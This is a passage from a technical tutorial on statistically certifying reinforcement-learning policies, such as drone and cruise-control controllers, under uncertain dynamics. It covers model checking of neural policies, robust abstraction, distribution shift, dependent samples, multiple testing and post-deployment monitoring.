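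The engineer can also certify one policy at two performance levels. Suppose that sampling certifies λ = 0.71 with a risk of 2.7%, and a robust proof shows that the same policy achieves at least 0.3 in every model in the set. The guaranteed success probability for one mission rises only slightly, from 0.691 to 0.699. But the operator now knows that the drone has at least a 30% chance of arriving even in the worst model in the set, whereas the sampling certificate alone would allow that chance to be zero.

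## Policies given by neural networks, and continuous state spaces

In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that maps a description of the current state to an action, or to a probability for each action. The weights do not change after training, so the network is a fixed policy, and the held-out bound applies to it however many weights it has. The difficulty is computing V(π, θ) for each sampled model.

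### Querying the network in every reachable state

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, present a tool that combines reinforcement learning with the model checker Storm. For a model with finitely many states, it turns the network and the MDP into a Markov chain:

1. Put the initial state on a list.
2. Take a state from the list, feed it to the network and read off the action.
3. Find the possible next states under that action and add any new ones to the list.
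4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.
5. Check the resulting Markov chain with Storm.

The program uses only the network's output, so the size of the chain depends on how many states the policy can reach, not on the number of layers or neurons. In a taxi benchmark with 8,576 states, the trained policy can reach only 252, and building the chain took less than five seconds.

The saving is much smaller in a benchmark where an agent has to avoid two moving obstacles on a grid. On a 10×10 grid, the agent and each obstacle can be in any of 100 cells, which gives a million combinations, all of them reachable under the policy. The chain still has a quarter as many transitions as the full MDP, which was too large for Storm on the same laptop.

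| Grid | States in the chain | Transitions | Building | Checking | Expected steps before a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 | 1,000,000 | 29 million | 3,106 s | 226 s | 471 |
| 11×11 | 1,771,561 | 52 million | 3,909 s | 314 s | 546 |
| 12×12 | 2,985,984 | 89 million | 6,619 s | failed | |

The laptop had 8 GB of memory, so a computer with more memory could handle larger grids. But the number of states grows with the sixth power of the grid's side, so doubling the side multiplies the number of states by 64.

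Gross and colleagues check policies in known models, not in models sampled from a distribution. The method extends easily to sampled models, because the network does not receive θ and so chooses the same action in a given state in every model. If the models share a graph, the engineer can build the chain once and substitute each sampled θ. For the 10×10 grid, checking 300 models would take about 19 hours, and rebuilding the chain for each would add nearly 11 days.

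This shortcut fails if θ changes the set of states. For example, Gross and colleagues test a taxi policy with fuel tanks of different sizes, and a larger tank adds fuel levels that the old chain does not contain.

Later applications of the tool show why one model may not be enough. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, analyses a treatment model estimated from about 17,000 patient records. The trained policy achieves the highest survival probability possible in that model, but it relies mainly on earlier doses rather than on the patient's changing condition. Gross warns that such a policy may not work beyond the training data. Checking it in models drawn from the statistical uncertainty in the records would show how much its success depends on the estimated probabilities, but not how it would perform in a hospital with different patients.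 A bridge maintenance study with the same tool, *COOL-MC* (2026), uses synthetic transition probabilities, so its exact results describe an invented model.

### Networks that choose at random

Many training methods produce a network that gives each action a probability. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, extend the construction to such policies. They follow every action with positive probability and average over the actions:

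T_π(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) · T(s, a, s′), with the sum running over all actions a.

If the network chooses "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to state B with probability 0.2, this adds 0.06 to the probability of moving to B.

The original tool followed only the most likely action in each state. This is faster but can give a completely wrong answer, as it does in a climbing game with falling objects.

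| Benchmark | Actions followed | States | Time | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing game | likeliest only | 8,192 | 146 s | 0 |
| Climbing game | all | 40,960 | 1,313 s | 1 |
| Obstacle avoidance, 100 steps | likeliest only | 625 | 1.5 s | 0.84 |
| Obstacle avoidance, 100 steps | all | 15,625 | 1,325 s | 0.84 |

The requirement in the climbing game has no deadline, so even a small chance of a bad move can make a collision certain if the danger keeps recurring.

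Following all actions also removes the saving in states. In every benchmark that Gross and Spieker tried, the randomised policy could reach as many states as the full model contains. This is typical of networks with a softmax output, because softmax divides the exponential of each action's score by the sum of the exponentials and so gives every action a positive probability.

The check that needs less computation is exact if the deployed system also takes the most likely action every time. But that policy differs from the randomised one, and it may lose the protection that randomising gives when θ is unknown, as in the two-route example.

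### Grouping continuous states into regions

A car's position and speed are real numbers, so no program can visit every state. Abstraction instead groups states into regions and bounds what can happen in each. COOL-MC offers a simple version of this for finite models. If a taxi's sensor cannot distinguish fuel levels 8, 9 and 10, the tool permits any action the network would choose at one of those levels, then computes the best and worst cases.

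Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to continuous states and randomised networks. They assume that the environment is known and deterministic, so the policy is the only source of randomness. Their method bounds the probability of a failure within k steps:

1. Start with a region that contains all the initial states.
2. Compute the lowest and highest score that the network can give each action anywhere in the region.
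3. Convert the scores into lower and upper bounds on the action probabilities.
4. If any of these intervals is wider than a chosen threshold, split the region and return to step 2 for each part.
5. For each action, compute a region that contains every possible next state.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the new regions until k steps are covered.
7. Solve the resulting interval MDP for the highest failure probability. A region counts as a failure if any state in it is one.

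Step 2 uses mixed-integer linear programming, which optimises a linear function when some variables must be whole numbers. Each hidden neuron in these networks outputs the larger of its input and zero, and a whole-number variable records which of the two it outputs. The amount of computation therefore grows with the size of the network, unlike in COOL-MC.

For step 3, suppose that the score for braking lies between 1 and 2 and the score for accelerating between 0 and 0.5. The probability of braking is highest when its own score is 2 and the other is 0, which gives e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88. It is lowest at scores of 1 and 0.5, which give 0.62. With a threshold of 0.33 the region can stay whole, but with 0.1 it needs splitting. (The formula printed in the paper uses one minus the lowest score of the other action instead of the lowest score itself, apparently a misprint.)

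### The cruise-control experiment

In one of Bacci and Parker's benchmarks, a car follows another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second. The gap at the start is between 3 and 10 metres, and the following car's speed is between 26 and 32 metres per second. At each step, a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons chooses between speeding up and slowing down. The table gives upper bounds on the probability that the car hits the one in front within seven steps.

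| Shape of regions | Threshold | Merging | Regions | Time | Bound on the crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 3,776 | 29 min | 0.62 |
| Octagons | 0.5 | yes | 3,063 | 30 min | 0.12 |
| Octagons | 0.33 | yes | 6,394 | 60 min | 0.078 |
| Rectangles | 0.33 | no | 24,184 | 176 min | 0.040 |
| Octagons | 0.33 | no | 16,899 | 152 min | 0.031 |

"Merging" means that the program absorbs a new region into an earlier one that contains it. This saves time but makes the analysis coarser.

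All five bounds are valid, so the crash probability is at most 0.031. The bound of 0.62 is high because the regions are coarse, not because the policy drives dangerously. A high bound is weak evidence against a policy until the engineer has tried a finer abstraction. The shape of the regions can matter as much as their number. For a bouncing ball over 20 steps, rectangles gave a bound of 0.63 in 30 minutes, while octagons gave a proof in 33 minutes that the policy never fails.

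Building the regions took most of the time. With a three-hour limit, the longest horizons that Bacci and Parker could usually check were 6 to 20 steps.

If the speed of the car in front is unknown, an engineer with a distribution over speeds could sample 300 of them and repeat the analysis for each. At 152 minutes per model, this would take about 32 days on one machine. One minus the crash bound is a guaranteed lower bound on V, so the held-out formula applies. Alternatively, the engineer could treat the speed as an extra state variable that never changes. Each region would then cover a range of speeds, and the result would hold for all of them, but the extra dimension would require more regions.

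### Unknown noise and an unknown mass

Abstraction can produce policies as well as check them. In *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022) compute a controller for a system with both random noise and uncertain physical parameters. Their example is a drone flying in wind, where the drone's mass is known only to be between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. Weather data can supply samples of the wind's effect, but nothing indicates which masses are likely. They therefore sample the noise and require the guarantee to hold for every possible mass.

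The state x is a list of numbers, here the position and velocity, and u is the control input. The next state is

x′ = A(θ)x + B(θ)u + η,

where θ stands for the uncertain parameters, A(θ) and B(θ) are matrices, and η is noise drawn independently at each step from an unknown distribution. The method divides the safe part of the state space into cells, which become the states of an interval MDP. Each action aims at a target set. An action is available in a cell if some input would take the drone from any point of that cell into the target, assuming no noise and a nominal mass of 1 kg.

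The actual mass may differ, so the drone may miss the target even without noise. If a time step lasts one second, an input of 5 newtons takes a stationary 1 kg drone to a velocity of 5 metres per second. A drone of 0.75 kg would reach 6.7, and one of 1.25 kg only 4. For each cell and action, the method computes a box that contains the next state for every permitted mass. It then shifts this box by each noise sample and counts

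- the boxes that lie entirely inside a given cell, for a lower bound on the transition probability
- the boxes that at least touch the cell, for an upper bound.

Suppose that, out of 20,000 boxes, 15,000 lie inside a cell and 17,000 touch it, giving shares of 0.75 and 0.85. With 480 cells, one target per cell and 99% overall confidence, statistical margins widen the interval between these shares to roughly 0.73 to 0.87. More noise samples would shrink the margins but not the gap between 0.75 and 0.85, which comes from the boxes' size. Reducing that gap requires smaller cells and targets or a better measurement of the mass.

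Robust value iteration then finds the policy with the highest guaranteed success probability, λ. With the stated confidence over the noise samples, the controller achieves at least λ for every θ in the set, so the guarantee needs no ε.

### Ignoring the uncertain mass

In the main drone experiment, the drone had to reach a position of at least 8 within 12 steps while keeping its speed below 10. Badings and colleagues made the noise almost zero to isolate the effect of the mass. They compared their controller with one computed for a mass of exactly 1 kg, using 480 cells and 20,000 noise samples. For each initial state, they simulated the controller and tested whether its success probability was at least the guaranteed λ.

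When the true mass was at the edge of its range, the guarantee for the controller that ignored the uncertainty failed for 6% of the initial states. In simulated flights at 0.75 kg, that controller left the safe region. The robust controller's guarantee held for every initial state, even for masses somewhat outside the range. In a second experiment with two uncertain parameters, its guarantee also held up to the limits of their ranges.

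The 6% figure applies to one simple system, and most of the guarantees held even at the extreme masses. But the failures came from an error that more noise samples cannot correct.

Another experiment controlled the temperature in a building with five rooms and uncertain radiator output. The state has ten variables, a room temperature and a radiator temperature for each room. Even the coarsest grid, with 15 × 25 cells for each room, would have more than seven trillion cells for the whole building, and the program ran out of memory with two rooms. Badings and colleagues therefore analysed each room separately and treated heat from its neighbours as a bounded disturbance. The amount of computation then grows in proportion to the number of rooms, but the worst case may include combinations of temperatures that would never occur in the building.

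For one room on the finest grid, the model had 7,003 states and 82 million transitions, and the analysis took eight minutes. Without the radiator uncertainty, the model had 52 million transitions and the analysis took five minutes. It was therefore practical to include the uncertain parameter, but not to add state variables.

### When only simulation is feasible

An engineer has to use simulation when there are too many states to list and too many dimensions to divide into regions, and sometimes when the policy has memory. A recurrent network carries a vector of numbers from one step to the next, and this vector has to be part of the chain's state. Two histories that end in the same place usually leave different vectors, so with two possible outcomes per step, 20 steps can produce about a million of them. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent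 Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) run the policy to collect vectors that occur instead of listing every possible one. They then estimate how often the policy behaves badly, with a bound on the estimate's error.

For the certificate, the engineer can bound V in each held-out environment from repeated runs, as in the data-driven case. If new environments are easy to generate, the engineer can instead use a fresh one for every run. If 459 such runs all succeed, then with 99% confidence the average success probability over environments is at least 99%. If V were below 0.9 in more than a tenth of environments, the average failure probability would exceed 1%, so the risk at λ = 0.9 is at most 10%.

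Reaching about the same bound with repeated runs takes 44 environments with 88 successful runs in each, or 3,872 runs in total. Using a fresh environment for each run takes about an eighth as many runs but ten times as many environments, so it suits a simulator better than a drone team that has to wait for the weather to change.

The argument gives a useful bound only for policies that almost always succeed. If the average success probability is 0.7, the bound allows up to 75% of environments to have V below 0.6. With one run per environment, nobody can tell whether the failures are spread evenly or concentrated in a few bad environments.

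As *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) points out, guarantees from simulated runs need not cover the worst case.

### Runs without a time limit

Every simulation has to stop, which is a problem if the requirement has no deadline. Suppose a drone patrols indefinitely and has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing at each step. It is certain to crash eventually, yet 300 runs of 1,000 steps each will contain no crash with probability 0.74. A drone that can never crash would produce the same record. A model checker can distinguish the two cases by checking whether a crash state is reachable in the model's graph.

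If the requirement is to reach a target, counting unfinished runs as failures can give a very low lower bound on the probability of reaching it. To show that longer runs would change little, the engineer needs to know how quickly runs end. For example, if a run from any state has at least a 0.1 probability of ending within 100 steps, the probability that a run is unfinished after 8,800 steps is less than 1 in 10,000.

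General facts about the model rarely give a useful figure of this kind. In a chain with n states and a smallest transition probability p, where every state has a path to an end, the guaranteed probability of ending within n steps is only pⁿ. For 10,000 states and p = 0.1, that is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Work on continuous systems with unknown dynamics often sets a finite horizon. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) sets one for neural controllers subject to unknown disturbances, following standard practice in aviation and the car industry. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction, which turns past prediction errors into a margin for new ones. For instance, the largest of 99 independent errors exceeds the next error with probability at least 99%. Ma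 and colleagues compute such a margin for each time step and check that the system stays safe within these margins. The failure probabilities can add up over a run. If each step's margin may fail with probability 0.1%, the guarantee for 100 steps may fail with probability up to 10%. They therefore train the policy both to earn a high reward and to lengthen the horizon for which the guarantee holds.

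### Proofs about a single step

A guarantee for unlimited time can come from a condition that every step preserves. A barrier function assigns a number to every state, for example negative for safe states and positive for crashes. If no step under the policy leads from a negative value to zero or a positive value, a run that starts at a negative value can never crash. Checking this requires looking only one step ahead from each state with a negative value, but if θ is uncertain, the condition must hold for every θ in the set.

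The barrier function may be a neural network, which then needs its own proof. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) concludes that such methods move the burden of verification instead of removing it.

Other tools prove properties of the policy network alone. For example, they can show that a robot never chooses "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, for any sensor noise within a given range. Such a proof doesn't use the environment's transition probabilities, so it holds for every θ but gives no reachability probability. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can pass this kind of test at every step and still fail as small errors build up over a long run.

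### Sizes reached so far

The cases below come from different problems and computers, so they indicate only the order of magnitude.

| Source | Policy | Size | Time | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues, 2022 | network, one action per state | 1.77 million states | 70 min | known |
| Gross and Spieker, 2024 | randomised network | 40,960 states | 22 min | known |
| Bacci and Parker, 2022 | randomised network | 24,184 regions, 7 steps | 176 min | known, no noise |
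| Badings and colleagues, 2022 | computed controller | 7,003 cells, 15 steps | 8 min | unknown noise, parameters in a set |

None of these rows combines a neural policy with uncertain dynamics. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues find that most methods still assume known or accurately approximated dynamics, and they identify scale as the main bottleneck for checking whole runs. Checking whole runs also has no standard benchmarks, so there is no common measure of the model size the newest methods can handle.

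The certificates of Schnitzer and colleagues come closest to filling the gap, since they cover policies from meta-reinforcement learning in environments known only from data. But the largest chain that Gross and colleagues checked has about 600 times as many transitions as Schnitzer and colleagues' drone model.

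## Testing the assumptions behind a certificate

A reviewer deciding whether to accept a certificate often sees little more than its numbers, which for Schnitzer and colleagues' drone are λ = 0.71, ε = 0.027 and 99% confidence. Numerical error in the model checker is avoidable, so the most likely cause of a misleading certificate is a false assumption. The reviewer can often calculate how much a false assumption adds to the risk.

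### Deployment in different conditions

The certificate bounds the probability of the set B of bad models, those with V(π, θ) < λ, under the distribution P that supplied the samples. The drone may meet a different distribution P′ in service. The total variation distance δ between P and P′ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set. Since B is one such set,

P′(B) ≤ P(B) + δ ≤ ε + δ.

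Alternatively, suppose that no set of models is more than c times as likely under P′ as under P. Applying this to B gives

P′(B) ≤ c·P(B) ≤ cε.

Neither step uses the samples again, so the confidence remains 99%. The table applies both bounds to ε = 2.7%.

| Change | δ | ε + δ | c | cε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of days have a kind of weather that never occurs under P | 0.05 | 7.7% | none | none |
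| Storms occur on 30% of days instead of 10% | 0.20 | 22.7% | 3 | 8.1% |
| Records cover four equal seasons, but the drone flies in only one | 0.75 | 77.7% | 4 | 10.8% |

The reviewer can use whichever bound is smaller. The second bound is usually better when familiar conditions become more common, but it fails for conditions that are entirely new.

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves the same additive rule for a guarantee about optimisation software. *When Environments Shift* (2026) builds the correction into the calibration of a safe planner. Under this rule, a team that wants a policy's risk to be at most 5% after a shift of δ = 0.02 must certify a risk of at most 3%. At 99% confidence, that takes 152 held-out models instead of 90. If δ is 0.05 or more, no number of models is enough for this target.

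Total variation can be large even when conditions change very little. Suppose a valley has 100 zones with independent wind speeds, each uniform between 0 and 10 metres per second. If every wind speed rises by 0.1 metres per second, δ is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63.

Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, use the Wasserstein distance μ instead. Imagine pairing each old θ with a new one so that the average distance within the pairs is as small as possible. That average is μ. If a new θ is bad, either its partner lies within a chosen distance R, or the two are further apart. The second case has probability at most μ/R, because otherwise the average distance would exceed μ. The risk under the new distribution is therefore at most

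ε_R + μ/R,

where ε_R bounds the probability that a θ drawn from P has a bad model within distance R.

Campi and colleagues prove this for a class of convex problems, but the two-case argument also works for held-out models. The engineer replaces V(π, θᵢ) with a proven lower bound on V for all θ within R of θᵢ. With 300 models, ε_R is 1.5% at 99% confidence. If μ is 0.1 metres per second and R is 2, the total is 6.5%. If the engineer knows that no wind changes by more than 0.1 metres per second, R = 0.1 covers every pair and the second term disappears. In both cases, λ becomes the lowest of the new bounds, which may be well below 0.71.

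In one test, Campi and colleagues drew 500 points from a disk of radius 1 and bounded the probability that a new point would lie outside the smallest convex region containing them. With μ = 0.001 and 99.9% confidence, the bound was 0.209. Two deliberately harmful shifts produced actual risks of 0.072 and 0.118. *Data-Driven Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs in Nonstationary Environments* (Yan, Parise and Bitar, 2022) uses the same distance when the records come from a distribution that changed over the years.

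All these formulas need a limit on the shift, and the samples from P cannot provide one. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) likewise starts from an assumed limit, which an engineer may be able to estimate from data. With 900 continuous parameters, δ cannot be estimated directly, because two finite samples will share no value of θ. Comparing the values of V(π, θ) on old and new days is easier, since only the probability of B matters.

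In robot experiments, a moderate shift in conditions can push violations above the intended limit. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) calibrates when a robot abstains so that violations should stay below 5%. The median violation rate was 2.7% in the original conditions and at most 4.4% under two milder shifts and on a different task suite. It rose to 8.7% when a noise parameter was set to 0.25, outside its calibrated range, and to 11.2% at 0.30. The paper recommends calibrating over a slightly wider range than the robot is likely to meet.

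Sometimes the policy changes the distribution. For example, a retransmission rule may work well when tested on one radio but congest the channel when thousands of radios use it. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) studies problems in which the distribution depends on the deployed decision. For a certificate, the remedy is to collect the held-out samples while the policy runs at its intended scale.

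### Days that resemble the day before

The risk bound depends on the number of independent draws. Suppose the 300 environments are consecutive days. Each day has the same weather as the day before with probability 2/3, and otherwise its weather is a fresh draw from P. A spell of weather then lasts three days on average.

As before, the bound is false only if all the days miss the worst share ε of models. If every day so far has missed it, the next day does so with probability 2/3 + (1/3)(1 − ε), or 1 − ε/3. The probability that all 300 days miss it is therefore

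(1 − ε)(1 − ε/3)²⁹⁹.

Setting this to 0.01 gives ε = 4.5%, the bound for about 100 independent models. If the weather persists from one day to the next with probability ρ, the effective N is roughly (1 − ρ)N. When spells last ten days, 300 days count as only about 30 independent ones, and the bound rises to 15%.

The correlation between V(π, θ) on successive days is a warning sign, and in this simple model it equals ρ. It can mislead if storms last longer than other weather, so the reviewer should also count storms instead of stormy days, because twelve stormy days from two storms are closer to two independent observations than to twelve.

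*Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) also warns that the raw number of examples can mislead when data are dependent. *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* (2023) extends scenario bounds to dependent samples. For conformal prediction, *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) shows that dependence raises the average error rate by at most the smallest value, over all gaps τ, of

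τ/(N + 1) + 2b(τ),

where b(τ) measures the dependence that remains after τ days. For three-day spells and 300 days, this adds about 5 percentage points. In the simple weather model the average risk is only about 1% in total, so the general formula can be very cautious. *Doubly Robust Adaptive Conformal Inference for Causal Effects Under Temporal Dependence* (2026) finds the same in simulations. With 2,000 time steps, the formula allows a loss of 3.3 percentage points at a correlation of 0.90 and 23 points at 0.99, but the measured coverage hardly changed.

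The simplest fix is to space out the recorded days. If they are 30 days apart, the probability that any spell links two of them is below 0.2%, which lowers the confidence from 99% to 98.8%. However, 300 days at that spacing require 25 years of records.

Even a valid certificate gives the risk only for a day chosen at random. If the policy fell short of λ today and the weather persists with probability 2/3, the risk that it falls short again tomorrow is at least 67%, so an operator should not rely on the 2.7% after a bad day such as a storm.

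### Wind that turns during a flight

The certificate assumes that θ stays fixed for a whole run. In the earlier example of two gates, if θ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, the drone passes both gates with probability 0.16 under either value, so λ = 0.16 has zero risk. If θ is instead drawn independently at each gate, a quarter of runs have θ = 0.2 at the first gate and 0.8 at the second, and the probability of passing both falls to 0.04. The risk at λ = 0.16 therefore rises from zero to 25%, even though the sample included both values of θ.

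To detect such changes, the engineer can split each day's records by time of day. For example, the drone might drift on 100 of 1,000 moves in the morning and 160 of 1,000 in the afternoon. If the drift probability were constant, a difference this large would occur less than once in 10,000 cases.

One way to handle weather that changes during a run is to make it part of the drone's state, as Badings and colleagues do. The parameters that govern how the weather changes then stay fixed for the run. Another way is to treat the day's whole sequence of winds as one draw of θ. The held-out formula still applies, but the model checker needs a separate copy of the states for each period, so with 24 hourly periods a model with 10,000 states grows to 240,000.

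For slow changes, correcting λ may be enough. If the true transition probabilities at every step are within total variation distance d of those for the fixed θ, the success probability over k steps changes by at most kd. With 100 steps and d = 0.0005, λ falls from 0.71 to 0.66.

### Policies tested on the same held-out models

As in the data-driven case, a team that picks the best of several policies on the same held-out models has to divide β among them. With 300 models and 99% confidence, the bound is 1.5% for a single policy. For the best of 20 it is

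1 − (0.01/20)^(1/300) = 2.5%.

Without this correction, the stated confidence can be much too high. Suppose that 20 policies each have a true risk of 1.6% at a given λ and that their results are independent. The probability that at least one policy reaches λ in all 300 models is about 15%. The team would then wrongly certify a risk of 1.5%, although the permitted probability of such an error is only 1%.

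The reviewer cannot tell from the final results how many policies the team tried, and so needs a log of every check. The log matters even more if the team redesigned the policy after seeing which held-out days went badly, because those days have then become training data. In that case, dividing β by the number of attempts does not make the certificate valid, and the team needs new models. The division remains valid if the team learns only whether each candidate met a fixed standard and stops at the first one that passes. Each new candidate then depends only on all earlier ones having failed, so the team could have listed the candidates in advance.

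Some teams keep updating a policy and cannot say in advance how many versions they will test. They can give test number j the share β/(j(j + 1)), because these shares never add up to more than β, however many tests they run. With 300 held-out models and β = 0.01, the bound is 1.8% for the first candidate, 3.1% for the tenth and 4.5% for the hundredth.

In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) use this schedule to test new policies on recorded runs of the policy already in service. They weight each run by how much more or less likely the new policy is than the old one to choose the same actions. If the new policy is twice as likely to choose the recorded action at each of ten steps, the run's weight is 1,024, so the method suits new policies that differ little from the old one. The guarantee concerns the average cost in one real environment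 and therefore has no ε. A poor simulator does not invalidate the guarantee, but may increase the real data each test needs. After rejecting a policy, they reuse the data to test the next one, provided nobody used those data or the test results to design it.

### How badly the policy can fail

In the 2.7% of environments that the certificate leaves out, the success probability could be 0.70 or zero. The certificate does, however, imply a bound on the average over the worst share a of environments, as long as a is larger than ε. At most ε of them fall below λ and count as zero, and the rest achieve at least λ, so the average is at least

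(1 − ε/a)λ.

| Environments included | Guaranteed average success probability |
|---|---|
| all | 0.69 |
| worst half | 0.67 |
| worst tenth | 0.52 |
| worst twentieth | 0.33 |
| worst 2.7% | 0 |

If the engineer cares about the mean over all environments, the measured values can give a better bound. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) uses several standard inequalities to bound a policy's average result in one environment. The same inequalities apply to the average of V across environments. Suppose that V is known exactly in 300 held-out environments and averages 0.85, and that the engineer wants 99% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a lower bound of 0.76 on the mean. If the standard deviation is 0.05, an empirical Bernstein bound, which takes the spread into account, gives 0.80.

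A higher mean does not improve the worst days and may hide a few disastrous ones. A reviewer who worries about those should ask for a robust proof or a separate certificate for the most serious outcome. Failing to arrive may mean landing safely in a field or crashing into a crowd, and a reachability probability does not distinguish between them. The team can use the same held-out models to certify an upper bound on the crash probability if it divides β between the two claims.

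### Events missing from the model

Suppose the model omits the drone's battery. The modelled drone can wait indefinitely for the wind to drop, while the real one has to land after 20 minutes. Every sampled model has the same defect, so neither drawing 300,000 values of θ instead of 300 nor robust verification over all values of θ would reveal it.

Even a rare event matters over a long run if the model omits it. If an unmodelled motor fault ends the flight with probability 0.001 at each step, independently of everything else, a 100-step flight avoids the fault with probability 0.905, which reduces a success probability of 0.71 to 0.64.

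If even one transition recorded in a real flight is impossible in the model, the model is wrong. If 459 flights on independently chosen days contain no such transition, then at 99% confidence at most 1% of flights contain one. The reviewer can then subtract 0.01 from the guaranteed success probability for one mission, lowering it from 0.69 to 0.68. The combined confidence is 98%, because the original guarantee and the 1% bound may each be false with probability 1%.

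A model can also omit relevant history. If a drone drifts more often once its motors are hot, its position and the weather alone do not determine the transition probabilities. Comparing drift frequencies early and late in flights would reveal the problem, and adding motor temperature to the state would fix it.

A certificate based directly on real runs avoids both problems, because it needs no list of states or transitions. In the multi-task paper, Schnitzer and colleagues compared such certificates with ones based on interval models in two grid worlds, using the same number of environments and runs. The run-based bounds were consistently tighter, especially on the larger grid.

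If the runs come from a simulator, they also lack whatever the simulator omits. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) computes a margin for the difference between the simulated and real average next state, valid over the whole state space with a stated confidence. A designer can treat this margin as a disturbance that the controller must withstand. The multi-task paper leaves the transfer from simulation to reality for future work, so its certificates do not yet include a term for this difference.

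### Monitoring after deployment

A single mission doesn't reveal the reachability probability V, since it can fail when V = 0.99 or succeed when V = 0.05. But the certificate implies that a mission on a fresh day succeeds with probability at least 0.69, and a series of missions can test that figure.

An operator who repeats an ordinary significance test after every flight will eventually get a false alarm. Tangri and Calliess use a betting test that remains valid however often the operator checks the result. A simple version for the drone works as follows.

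1. Start with an imaginary capital of 1.
2. After each failure, multiply it by 1.69. After each success, multiply it by 0.69.
3. Raise the alarm if the capital reaches 100.

If missions fail with probability 0.31, the expected multiplier is 0.31 × 1.69 + 0.69 × 0.69 = 1, so the capital does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the capital has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however many missions are run.

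Nine failures in a row trigger the alarm. If the success rate drops to 0.5, detection takes about 60 missions. For smaller drops the operator should use multipliers closer to 1, but even the best choice takes about 250 missions to detect a drop to 0.6 and 1,300 to detect a drop to 0.65. If a drone's success rate falls from 85% to 70%, the alarm will probably never go off, because 70% is still above the guaranteed level.

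The test should include only one mission per day, because otherwise ten failures in one storm could cause an alarm. Schnitzer and colleagues point out in their multi-task paper that repeated runs in one environment are not independent draws from the whole distribution.

Several flights on the same day show whether that day was bad. If V were 0.71, 100 flights in a day would produce 50 or fewer successes less than once in 10,000 days, so the operator can count the days with such a result. If the certificate is correct and the days are independent, the probability of eight or more such days in 100 is below 1%.

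In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) train a policy with a guaranteed limit on its average cost. They treat a violation of this limit as evidence that the environments have changed. Their detector can report a harmful change, no harmful change or an unknown result. It ignores changes that do not affect the cost, such as different lighting for a drone that flies equally well in any light. In simulation and on hardware, it detected harmful changes within a handful of trials.

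Small changes take much longer to detect. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies classifiers that may decline to answer, including under a shift where the inputs look the same but the correct answers change. Within 2,000 probes, monitoring detected only 11.3% of a 2.5% shift of this type. A drone has the same problem if worn propellers make a familiar wind more dangerous, because the weather records will look normal.

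Operators should therefore also watch for earlier warning signs, such as winds outside the sampled range, transitions missing from the model and rising drift frequencies. An alarm may occur because the distribution has changed, the model is wrong, or the certificate was one of the 1% that were false from the start. In each case the operator should ground the drone or switch to a more cautious policy until a new certificate is ready.

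### What a certificate must state

- **Policy:** the exact version, any memory it uses and whether it needs to know θ.
- **Claim:** the requirement and any deadline, with λ, ε and 1 − β.
- **Samples:** the source, dates and spacing of the environments, the effective N and the number discarded.
- **Evaluation:** whether V comes from a model checker, intervals or repeated runs, and the permitted error of each estimate.
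- **Previous use:** every policy and performance level that the team tried on the held-out models.
- **Model:** what it leaves out, and whether θ can change during a run.
- **Tolerance for change:** the largest acceptable shift. If the highest acceptable risk is 10%, an ε of 2.7% allows δ up to 0.073 or c up to 3.7.
- **Severity:** what can happen in the failing environments, with a separate bound for the worst outcome if there is one.
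- **Monitoring:** what the operator records, which result triggers an alarm and what happens next.
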